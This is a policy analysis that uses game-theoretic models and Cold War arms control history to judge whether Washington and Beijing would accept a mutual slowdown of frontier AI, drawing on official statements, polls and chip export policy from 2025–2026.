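With the illustrative payoffs, a government in a prisoner's dilemma gets 2 in every round if it matches its rival's restraint. If it exploits that restraint and the rival never slows again, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Matching is better if the government values each round more than half as much as the one before. A government in a deadlock would get 1 in every round from matching, but 3 once and 2 in every later round from racing, so it would race however much it valued the future.

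On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. Nogee notes that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little at first and embarrassed Washington. According to McDonnell, both sides hurried through many tests before the moratorium was firmly in place seven months after the announcement. It then lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

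For most of that time neither side had a treaty to enforce. The United States declared itself free to resume testing from 1 January 1960, but the moratorium survived another twenty months. This is strong evidence that Washington did not then prefer a testing race to a mutual pause. It is weaker evidence about disarmament in general, because a test ban would leave existing arsenals intact. International opinion also discouraged testing, so a government might have kept to the pause even if its generals saw no military benefit in it.

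### Paying for inspection

Inspection is mainly valuable to a government that would accept restraint if it could check its rival's compliance. Spending money on detection methods, giving up some secrecy or sending experts to work on a shared system is therefore stronger evidence of such willingness than a speech. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Nogee calls the conference an "unqualified success", which he says was rare after the Second World War. The governments that took part were at least helping to make an agreement possible.

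Even a country's stance on inspections can reflect other motives. Inspectors can spy, and an open country gives up less by admitting them than a secretive one does. Under Open Skies, the United States would have given up relatively little secrecy, while the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to American cameras. McDonnell reports that Moscow definitively rejected the plan two weeks after Eisenhower announced it. That refusal showed how much Moscow valued secrecy, but not whether it would have preferred an arms race to a treaty with less intrusive inspections.

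The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, whom Nogee cites, thought that Moscow resisted controls partly because the proposed treaties offered too little in return. A government that thinks this way would have deadlock preferences about a small agreement with intrusive inspections, but it might accept the same inspections as part of a much larger one that saved it more money and removed more of the threat its rival posed.

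A government can also use demands for inspection to avoid an agreement. No inspection system can rule out every violation, so a government that insists on certainty can always refuse. Eisenhower moved away from insisting on certainty in a November 1959 letter to Senator Hubert Humphrey. He wrote that even the best agreement would probably carry some risk of evasion, and that governments had to weigh this against the enormous risks of an unchecked arms race. A useful sign that a government wants an agreement is that it states in advance what standard of inspection would satisfy it, and keeps to that standard when the technology improves.

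A government may also raise its verification standard for honest reasons. After a series of tests in 1958, American scientists found that underground explosions were harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought. Washington then argued for a more extensive control system, and Soviet experts rejected some of the new studies. Someone who saw only the diplomatic exchange could have mistaken the American request for a new demand designed to be rejected, or the Soviet reply for proof that Moscow wanted to cheat.

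### What officials say in private

A government's private papers can reveal reasons that it hides from its rival and its voters. They are most useful when officials discuss what they would do if the other side complied, because a government that rejects an agreement only for fear of cheating is not in deadlock.

These papers usually appear too late to help with current policy. Evangelista relied partly on a June 1955 memorandum from Defense Secretary Charles Wilson to Eisenhower. Reagan administration officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982, and the full text became available only in July 1989, after Evangelista requested it. US or Chinese government documents about AI could remain secret for as long.

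Officials also write to win arguments with each other. The State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists separate papers from Stassen, the Joint Chiefs, Wilson and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in the weeks before the National Security Council met on 30 June 1955. Any one of these papers would be a poor guide to what the government as a whole would have accepted. The decision that followed and the withdrawal in September are better evidence of which view prevailed.

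Another danger arises when one country's archives are open and the other's are closed. In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) point out that scholars could eventually interview American officials about their intentions, but had to study Soviet policy through circumstantial evidence. To work out what Moscow wanted, they examined the military balance, relations with the West and China, the economy and disagreements among Soviet leaders, because they did not think speeches alone could reveal it.

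Even those clues could be ambiguous, because a united leadership might find it easier to sign an agreement, but a leader with rivals might use a bold disarmament proposal to defeat them. Bloomfield and colleagues also recognised that Moscow might want to reduce tension without intending to accept serious inspection. Historians who have records of one government's private doubts but only the other's public promises can easily conclude that the more secretive government was the more cooperative one.

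### Asking the people who decide

The psychologist Scott Plous used a more direct method in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985). He surveyed US senators and people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. He concluded that the nuclear arms race might be a "perceptual dilemma". Both sides ranked mutual disarmament first, but each thought the other most wanted to be the only one armed.

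In this report's terms, each side has assurance-game preferences but wrongly believes the other would exploit its restraint. Both therefore race, and each can cite the other's weapons as proof of that belief.

This diagnosis implies that a convincing first move could do more good than it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Plous tested this experimentally in a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987). Some participants faced an opponent that matched their choices throughout, while others faced one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then switched to matching. Participants whose opponent only matched them stayed competitive in both the perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma. When the opponent began by cooperating, participants cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

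Two governments that only match each other can therefore stay in a race that neither wants, and their behaviour will not reveal that neither wants it. If one of them took a limited step first, that might reveal it. But participants in a laboratory risk very little by trusting someone, whereas a government that slows down in a real deadlock would only give its rival an advantage.

Plous returned to the subject in *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993). He argued that the superpowers misjudged each other in much the same way. A survey of Australian members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace activists did not reproduce the pattern he found. Respondents more often described the superpowers' relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, and they often saw both countries as aggressive. This does not refute Plous's explanation, because the Australians were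 judging two foreign governments.

The more serious objection is that people can state a preference without having to act on it. A senator who tells a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best does not have to close a weapons factory, admit inspectors or explain the decision to voters. People standing in for Soviet leaders had even less at stake, and may have reported what they thought those leaders believed. Public declarations have the same weakness. Before May 1955, the official Western position was that nuclear weapons should be completely eliminated, and anyone who took it as a statement of American preferences would not have expected what Stassen was about to recommend.

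Surveys also tend to describe mutual disarmament as already achieved. Respondents can then imagine it without inspections, cheating or an awkward transition, which makes R look better than any treaty a government could sign. A more informative survey would ask decision-makers whether they would accept a specific agreement, with a stated chance of undetected violations and a list of the programmes they would have to give up. It would also ask how they thought the other side would answer. Their answers might not match what they would do, but would help to separate people who reject restraint itself from those who doubt that their rival would join.

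### The tests side by side

Each prediction below concerns one government and one specific form of restraint. The last column gives reasons why a result might mislead.

| Evidence | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a balanced offer with reliable inspection | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | The terms or the inspections may be worse than they look |
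| Response when the rival accepts its own terms | Withdraws them or adds conditions | Tries to close the deal | Tries to close the deal | Hard bargaining can look like withdrawal |
| Behaviour after the rival slows | Races on | Races on, unless it expects the rival to resume | Slows once it believes the change is real | The rival may have paused only because it had finished a programme |
| Investment in verification | Little, except for spying or show | Invests, but may want loopholes for itself | Invests | Open countries lose less from inspection than secretive ones |
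| Private deliberations | Officials oppose restraint even if the rival complies | Officials want a binding agreement but would cheat if they could | Officials want restraint but doubt the rival | Departments disagree, and papers stay secret for decades |
| Surveys of decision-makers | They rank a mutual race above mutual restraint | They rank racing alone first and mutual restraint second | They rank mutual restraint first | Answers cost nothing |

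## What the record shows about Washington

President Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI development, and in September 2026 he rejected governing it jointly with China. Those remarks are the best public evidence that Washington may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint (P above R). Most other American statements express a wish to lead or a fear of stopping alone. A government in a prisoner's dilemma could have both, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Restraint here means a slowdown of frontier AI development in both countries, unless a paragraph describes something milder.

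### Strategies for staying ahead

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden administration directive on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan how to sustain American dominance in AI. The AI Action Plan followed six months later. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. In the National Security Strategy of late 2025, the White House called it a vital national interest that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, drive progress worldwide.

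None of these documents compares a race (P) with restraint by both countries (R). They set American leadership as the goal, which doesn't by itself imply that Washington prefers P to R. A freeze with inspections would also preserve an American lead, and an official who cared only about dominance might prefer it to a race the United States could lose.

The administration's economic aims are better evidence for Deadlock. The summary of the *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists deregulation, new infrastructure, semiconductor manufacturing and retraining for workers. In a separate order on exporting American AI technology, Trump wrote that AI "will define the future of economic growth, national security, and global competitiveness". A government that expects a lot of growth from AI would lose from a halt even if China complied. But the Action Plan also provides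 for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models), testing and biosecurity, so the administration was treating AI as at least somewhat dangerous.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was blunter at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where, according to Common Dreams, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He did not cite the risk that China would cheat, so the refusal was unconditional. But the proposals under discussion there came from the United Nations, whose new scientific panel on AI was meant to lead to shared standards and monitoring. A government can refuse the UN a role and still negotiate directly with its main rival, as Washington did with Moscow over nuclear weapons.

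On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These terms do not limit the pace of development.

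The companies accepted the accord without any matching promise from China, so Washington is willing to act alone on audits. It had already gone further in June 2026, when, according to Garekar, the administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because the United States had no AI safety law. The evidence for deadlock concerns the general speed of development, but a government that bans models over a specific danger might well agree with Beijing on limits for particular dangerous systems.

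### Conditional and unconditional refusals

In a May 2025 interview, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a similar reason in September 2026, saying that the United States did not need a moratorium "because we'll lose the race to China". Both men described the outcome in which America restrains alone (S). If China verifiably stopped, Vance's objection would disappear, but Johnson's might not, because Johnson also said that innovation had to continue.

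Vance's answer doesn't establish how he ranks P and R. A politician might oppose a pause whatever China does but still cite China, because "China would race ahead" is an easier argument to make in public than "we would lose the profits". The answer does show that he could discuss a pause without dismissing the idea.

Trump's statements in September 2026 are harder to read as conditional, because he made them after people had proposed that both countries slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together and on democratic governments to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, supported the call. According to a Fortune article, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Altman suggested that Trump and President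 Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

A reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he answered that the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He said people were warning of "things that won't happen" and that winning would help deal with the risks. Within days he called the concerns a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

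Just after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," according to an Al Jazeera report, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story.

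That objection would remain even if China kept every promise. Trump also denies the danger and expects to win, and in the LessWrong model those two beliefs are enough to produce deadlock preferences.

Trump's remarks allow weaker readings. He may have meant sharing technology when he said "integrate", and a government can keep its technology secret while accepting limits on it. A president who expects to bargain also has a reason to sound unwilling. Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails" on AI, and said that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways". His remarks fit deadlock better than the other two games, but the idea he dismissed was vague and he lost nothing by dismissing it.

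### Export controls and chip sales

American controls on chip exports show that Washington wants China to develop AI more slowly. A government in any of the three games would want this, because in all of them it prefers racing alone to a mutual race (T above P). In a deadlock, it would use controls to improve its odds in a race it is content to run. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would use them to lose less from a race it would rather end. In an assurance game, it would use them to protect itself until it could trust its rival.

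People who want safer AI also disagree about the controls. In May 2026 the news site Domino Theory described several of their positions. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, wants to tighten them so that the United States can write its own safety rules and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also favours tighter controls. It argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would spend less time on safety before each release, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group objects that "sharper competitive denial" would make technical talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would relax the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

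Salib would have Washington threaten to restrict trade unless China accepts a deal on the pace of development. Restricting a rival's supplies is therefore compatible with wanting mutual restraint, and may even be a way to get it.

However, successful controls could also create a preference for the race. With the LessWrong model's earlier payoffs (10 for winning, −4 for losing and −90 for a catastrophe) and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a mutual race is worth −1.65 to an evenly matched country and mutual restraint is worth 0, so the country is in a prisoner's dilemma. If controls on its rival raise its chance of winning above about 62 percent, the mutual race becomes worth more than 0 and the country has deadlock preferences. Even if Washington adopted controls because it feared the race, their success could give it less reason to end the race.

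The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chips. In January 2026 the administration approved limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's most powerful AI chips, but continued to withhold the more advanced B30A. By mid-May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

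The H200 sales are hard to reconcile with the belief that "whoever wins AI wins", because a government that expected the winner to dictate terms to the loser would have little reason to sell its rival powerful chips. The sales don't indicate restraint either, since they let China go faster while the United States did not slow down. They make more sense if the administration also values revenue and foreign customers for American technology, which Trump's export order promotes. A halt would lose some of that business, so the sales are slight evidence that the administration prefers the race. They may also have been a concession in a wider trade negotiation, in which case they are little evidence of its views on AI.

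### How far ahead the United States is

Officials have given different accounts of the American lead. In September 2025, Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had a "comfortable" lead in 2020 but that the gap had begun to "close significantly" by 2024 (The Star, *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*, 2025). A year after that testimony, Trump said the country led "by a lot".

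Outside estimates put the gap at months. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best one with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither estimate accounts for unreleased models or America's advantage in chips.

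A lead of a few months probably makes the United States the favourite, but how an official ranks the outcomes depends less on the exact size of that lead than on how dangerous they think the race is. With the payoffs above, a country with a 60 percent chance of winning prefers a mutual race if the risk of catastrophe is below 4.7 percent. At an 80 percent chance of winning, the threshold rises to 7.4 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would prefer the race in both cases, while someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would prefer it in neither. Trump and Amodei could therefore agree about how far ahead America is and still rank the outcomes differently.

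If a halt also deprived each country of benefits worth 5, the threshold for the country with a 60 percent chance of winning would rise to about 10 percent, close to some company leaders' estimates of the danger.

### Whose preference counts

Trump's ranking matters most while he is in office, because the president decides whether to negotiate with Beijing and his administration decides which chips to license. His advisers do not all reason as he does. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company leaders who wanted a slowdown that they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. Someone who most feared a Chinese victory would be unlikely to suggest that the leading American companies stop unilaterally. But Sacks may not have expected them to stop, since he also accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors.

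Amodei has stated the clearest conditional preference of any prominent American in the debate. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he supports a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. If he is sincere, he prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so he does not have deadlock preferences. His condition doesn't show whether he would race if China stopped first, so it fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the risks as overblown. His company sells chips in both countries and would lose business if they slowed AI development.

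Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In September their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive action now" to slow development. Congress could pass a law limiting what American companies build, although Trump could veto it. Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing, so the easiest result for it to produce is restraint by the United States alone. Trump would have to negotiate any treaty, and two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

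Opinion on dealing with China does not follow party lines. After the May summit in Beijing, Semafor asked senators about the planned talks on AI. Democrat Andy Kim and Republican James Lankford were open to them. Democrat Richard Blumenthal was wary because he doubted China could be trusted and expected it to steal intellectual property. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to end the "reckless competition" through an agreement with Xi.

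Congress has also pushed for tougher measures against China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on technology controls, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis also describes a White House memorandum accusing actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the output of American ones. A legislator could consistently support safety rules at home, tighter controls on China and a mutual slowdown.

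The public is more worried about AI than Trump is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace is about right and 8 percent said it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, so a treaty that limited speed might be more popular than a halt.

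Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want the United States to slow down alone, or only if China did too. A September poll for Politico came closer to measuring that preference. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

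The Politico question includes the possibility of falling behind, so it measures willingness to risk S, the payoff from pausing alone. People who answered no could still prefer a pause that China joined. Testing for deadlock would require polling people on limits that both countries had accepted and inspectors could check. Since 64 percent think AI is moving too fast, a majority would probably choose the limits. Voters who care most about the US lead might first want to know whether the agreement would preserve it.

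### The offer Trump has not had to answer

The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. But neither government has publicly offered the other equal limits on frontier development with reliable inspections. Trump has rejected a slowdown in general, but he has not had to refuse a specific treaty that Xi was ready to sign.

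He might refuse one because he thinks the danger is imaginary. He might also accept terms that preserved the American lead and that he could present as a victory. In that case, his September remarks would have reflected the deal he imagined more than a settled preference for racing. It is also unclear how he would respond if asked to give up less. The supporter in Scott Alexander's dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, suggests that both countries slow the training of new models but keep running the ones people already use. Refusing that offer would be stronger evidence of deadlock than refusing a complete halt, because the United States would give up less by accepting.

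Trump's private view of the danger is also unknown. In mid-September Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said he expected officials responsible for cyber, science and technology policy to meet that week to discuss next steps. Any discussion there of what the United States should do if China agreed to slow down would be better evidence than Trump's posts.

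## What the record shows about Beijing

When the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering". Two months earlier, President Xi Jinping had publicly called for measures to prevent humans from losing control of AI. A government could hold both positions in any of the three games. It might recognise the danger but value speed more, or it might want limits but object to the ones the Americans had in mind.

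Beijing's aims can be read in three ways. It may want to lead the world in AI and intend to race regardless of what Washington does. It may mainly want to spread useful AI through its economy and have little interest in superintelligence. Or it may be willing to accept limits on both countries, but not a freeze that leaves China permanently behind.

### Plans to lead the world

The best documentary evidence that Beijing seeks primacy is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council also wanted a "first-mover advantage" and stronger national defence (English translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*).

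Like the American strategies, the plan does not compare a race with mutual restraint. It calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but the risks it lists are lost jobs, violations of privacy and strains on law and international relations. It does not mention AI systems escaping human control, so it is poor evidence of how Beijing would weigh that danger against the gains from racing.

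Many of the plan's targets were also economic. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written with Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers calls the plan a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (*Full text*, 2026), Xi said the core industries of the "smart economy" had already reached 1 trillion yuan or more. If the two figures measure the same thing, China met the target about four years early and did not need the world's most capable AI to do so.

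The planners admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. A country that expects to lose a race has little reason to prefer it to a halt, unless the halt would harm it badly. Beijing may be more confident now. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent.

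### Spreading AI through the economy

Recent Chinese policy emphasizes using AI more than building the most powerful system. In August 2025 the State Council issued its blueprint for "AI Plus". In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the translator David Cowhig (2026) describes AI Plus as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. By mid-2026 more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications.

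Officials repeated this aim in 2026, the first year of the 15th Five-Year Plan. Chen Changsheng, who helped draft that year's Government Work Report, said the government wanted to "expand the breadth and depth of AI empowerment across all industries", according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Xi credited AI Plus with helping build a healthy environment for AI businesses, and cited smart home devices and automated manufacturing as results of the program.

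American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in October 2025 also contrasted China's "diffusion-first" approach with a "scale-first" American one aimed at AGI (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025).

If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, it would lose little from a ban on superintelligence and a lot from a general slowdown. It could then prefer a mutual ban to a mutual race, and a mutual race to a mutual slowdown. In that case, an American official who wanted to race to superintelligence because China was racing would also be mistaken about China.

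Spreading AI is hard to separate from racing to improve it. The first of the six fields in China's AI Plus initiative is science and technology, which includes automated research and engineering that could speed up the development of AI itself. A shortage of chips may also explain part of Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI. A country that cannot build the largest data centres has good reason to focus on using smaller models well, and might change its priorities if it obtained more computing power.

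### Answers to calls for a slowdown

Some Chinese experts have supported pausing or slowing AI development. In 2023, some from the mainland and Hong Kong backed an open letter calling for a pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, according to Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*. In *Superintelligence development*, an interview China Daily published in February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said it was better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster (Zeng, 2026). A commentator from the Communist Party's main newspaper conducted the interview, so the subject was at least open to public discussion. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

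The government was less receptive when the call came from American companies. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that AI bears on "the well-being of all humanity" and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

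Nobody had made China a balanced offer. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei's essay, which called for a slowdown, also urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Even a government that wanted mutual restraint might have rejected those terms, because China would have had to accept weaker hardware as well as a slower pace.

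Some Chinese commentators thought the slowdown was a trick. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told Qi that American companies wanted to stop their competitors from catching up. "No company will actually slow down," he said. By the end of November, however, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that their companies had slowed some work. Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

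Senior Chinese advisers responded at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, rather than a few company chiefs, should set the pace. He wanted governments to treat AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and room for innovation.

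Gao's remark is the clearest Chinese evidence for a deadlock over a general slowdown, because he objected to the loss of development and not to the terms. It resembles President Trump's refusal in that respect. But Gao is an adviser, and he was answering a call from companies while Washington itself was still refusing to slow down, so there was no American restraint to match.

Gao would also restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. That exception could be large. The Hong Kong panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that helps build its successors, and a strict rule against systems that change their own objectives might limit some of that work. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. Gao could therefore have deadlock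 preferences about a slowdown and still want a mutual limit on the most dangerous systems.

### A freeze that would leave China behind

Other Chinese statements concern fairness. Xi objected in Shanghai to "placing one country's security over that of others". In September Guo called for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Zeng argued that the countries with the most advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent reckless development. These statements are consistent with Salib's view that Beijing would accept limits but not permanent inferiority.

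Such a government can appear to be in a deadlock when it is bargaining over terms. The LessWrong model assigns payoffs of 10 for winning the race, −4 for losing it and −90 for a catastrophe. Suppose both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 4 percent and the United States' chance of winning at 60 percent. Suppose also that a freeze at today's positions is worth 3 to the United States and −3 to China, while limits that let China draw level are worth 0 to each.

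| Outcome | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's positions | −3 | 3 |
| Mutual race | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| Limits at parity | 0 | 0 |

China would refuse the freeze and the United States would refuse limits at parity, because each expects more from the race. Those refusals alone would not show a deadlock, because both governments would gain from a compromise that left the United States with a smaller advantage than the freeze would. If that advantage were worth 1.5 to the United States and −1.5 to China, both would do better than in the race, where the United States expects 0.6 and China expects −2.1. The same is true of any advantage worth between about 0.6 and 2.1 to the United States, if China loses the same amount.

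China could also refuse a freeze now and accept limits after catching up. An even race would be worth −0.7 to it, less than the 0 it would get from equal limits. But if Beijing put the risk at 2 percent, an even race would be worth 1.1, and it would refuse equal limits as well.

Under either estimate, Beijing would refuse a freeze today and could truthfully call it unfair. The complaint is therefore not evidence of whether China would sign an agreement after catching up. By then, Beijing might think its chances of winning were good enough to keep competing.

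A better test would be an offer to cap both countries' AI at the level the United States has already reached. The cap would stop the United States first and let China catch up. If Beijing objected only to being behind, it should find this offer attractive, and a refusal would suggest that it valued further progress more than mutual restraint. Beijing could propose this itself, but its public calls for fairness have not included specific terms for a slowdown.

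### What Xi means by loss of control

In his July speech, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this is the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

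Arcesati thinks Xi may not share the worries of Western safety researchers. Chinese officials have used "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, took a broad view of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power. But Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and Arcesati thinks this may show concern about flaws in the models themselves.

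The same ambiguity affects other Chinese warnings. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. According to Cowhig, one concern is that cheap, persuasive AI-generated writing might weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that Chen wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks soon.

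A ruling party worried about its survival has a strong reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control, but an equally strong reason to build systems that help it govern. It can also address many of its political concerns by censoring and monitoring AI at home. These warnings therefore make it less likely that Beijing thinks AI is harmless, but they do not establish that it would develop AI more slowly to reduce the danger.

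Earlier statements were sometimes stronger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's January 2025 warning against "reckless competition among countries", and cites the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, in which the foreign ministry called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Zhang's remark suggests that Beijing might want to stop in some circumstances, but an ability to halt a dangerous system in an emergency is much narrower than an agreement to slow the whole field. MIRI also chose these quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate.

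### Chips, open models and rules

China's conduct is also hard to classify. It has made AI a pillar of its plans for technological self-reliance, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, and the experts who met in October 2025 said Chinese companies were deploying their own increasingly capable chips. Any government would want domestic chips if its rival restricted the supply, whichever game it was in. Succeeding at making them could still make China more willing to race by improving its odds, just as successful export controls could for Washington.

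Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, so American companies can study and use them. Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the July conference. Like the American sale of H200 chips to China, these open releases are odd for a country that expects the winner of the race to dictate terms. They fit better with a government that wants wide adoption.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives a more competitive explanation for open release in *Forum*. She thinks free models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, although rising training costs and safety concerns may eventually end the practice. Open release can therefore be part of a contest for customers without being part of a race to superintelligence. It would also make restraint harder, because no government can recall a model once people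 around the world have downloaded it.

Domestic rules would be better evidence, because Beijing can use them to slow Chinese companies without any promise from Washington. After Xi's speech, Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. But Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes in the same collection that China still concentrated on the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models. She adds that Beijing began talking more about safety as its models approached the frontier, and leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Rules about what a chatbot may tell the public would not show a willingness to give up capability, as strict limits on training would.

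China has also promoted a new international organisation. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025 and said that the balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus", according to the Taipei Times (2025). A year later, countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Alongside this, China offered 5,000 training places for developing countries, regional centres for AI applications and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

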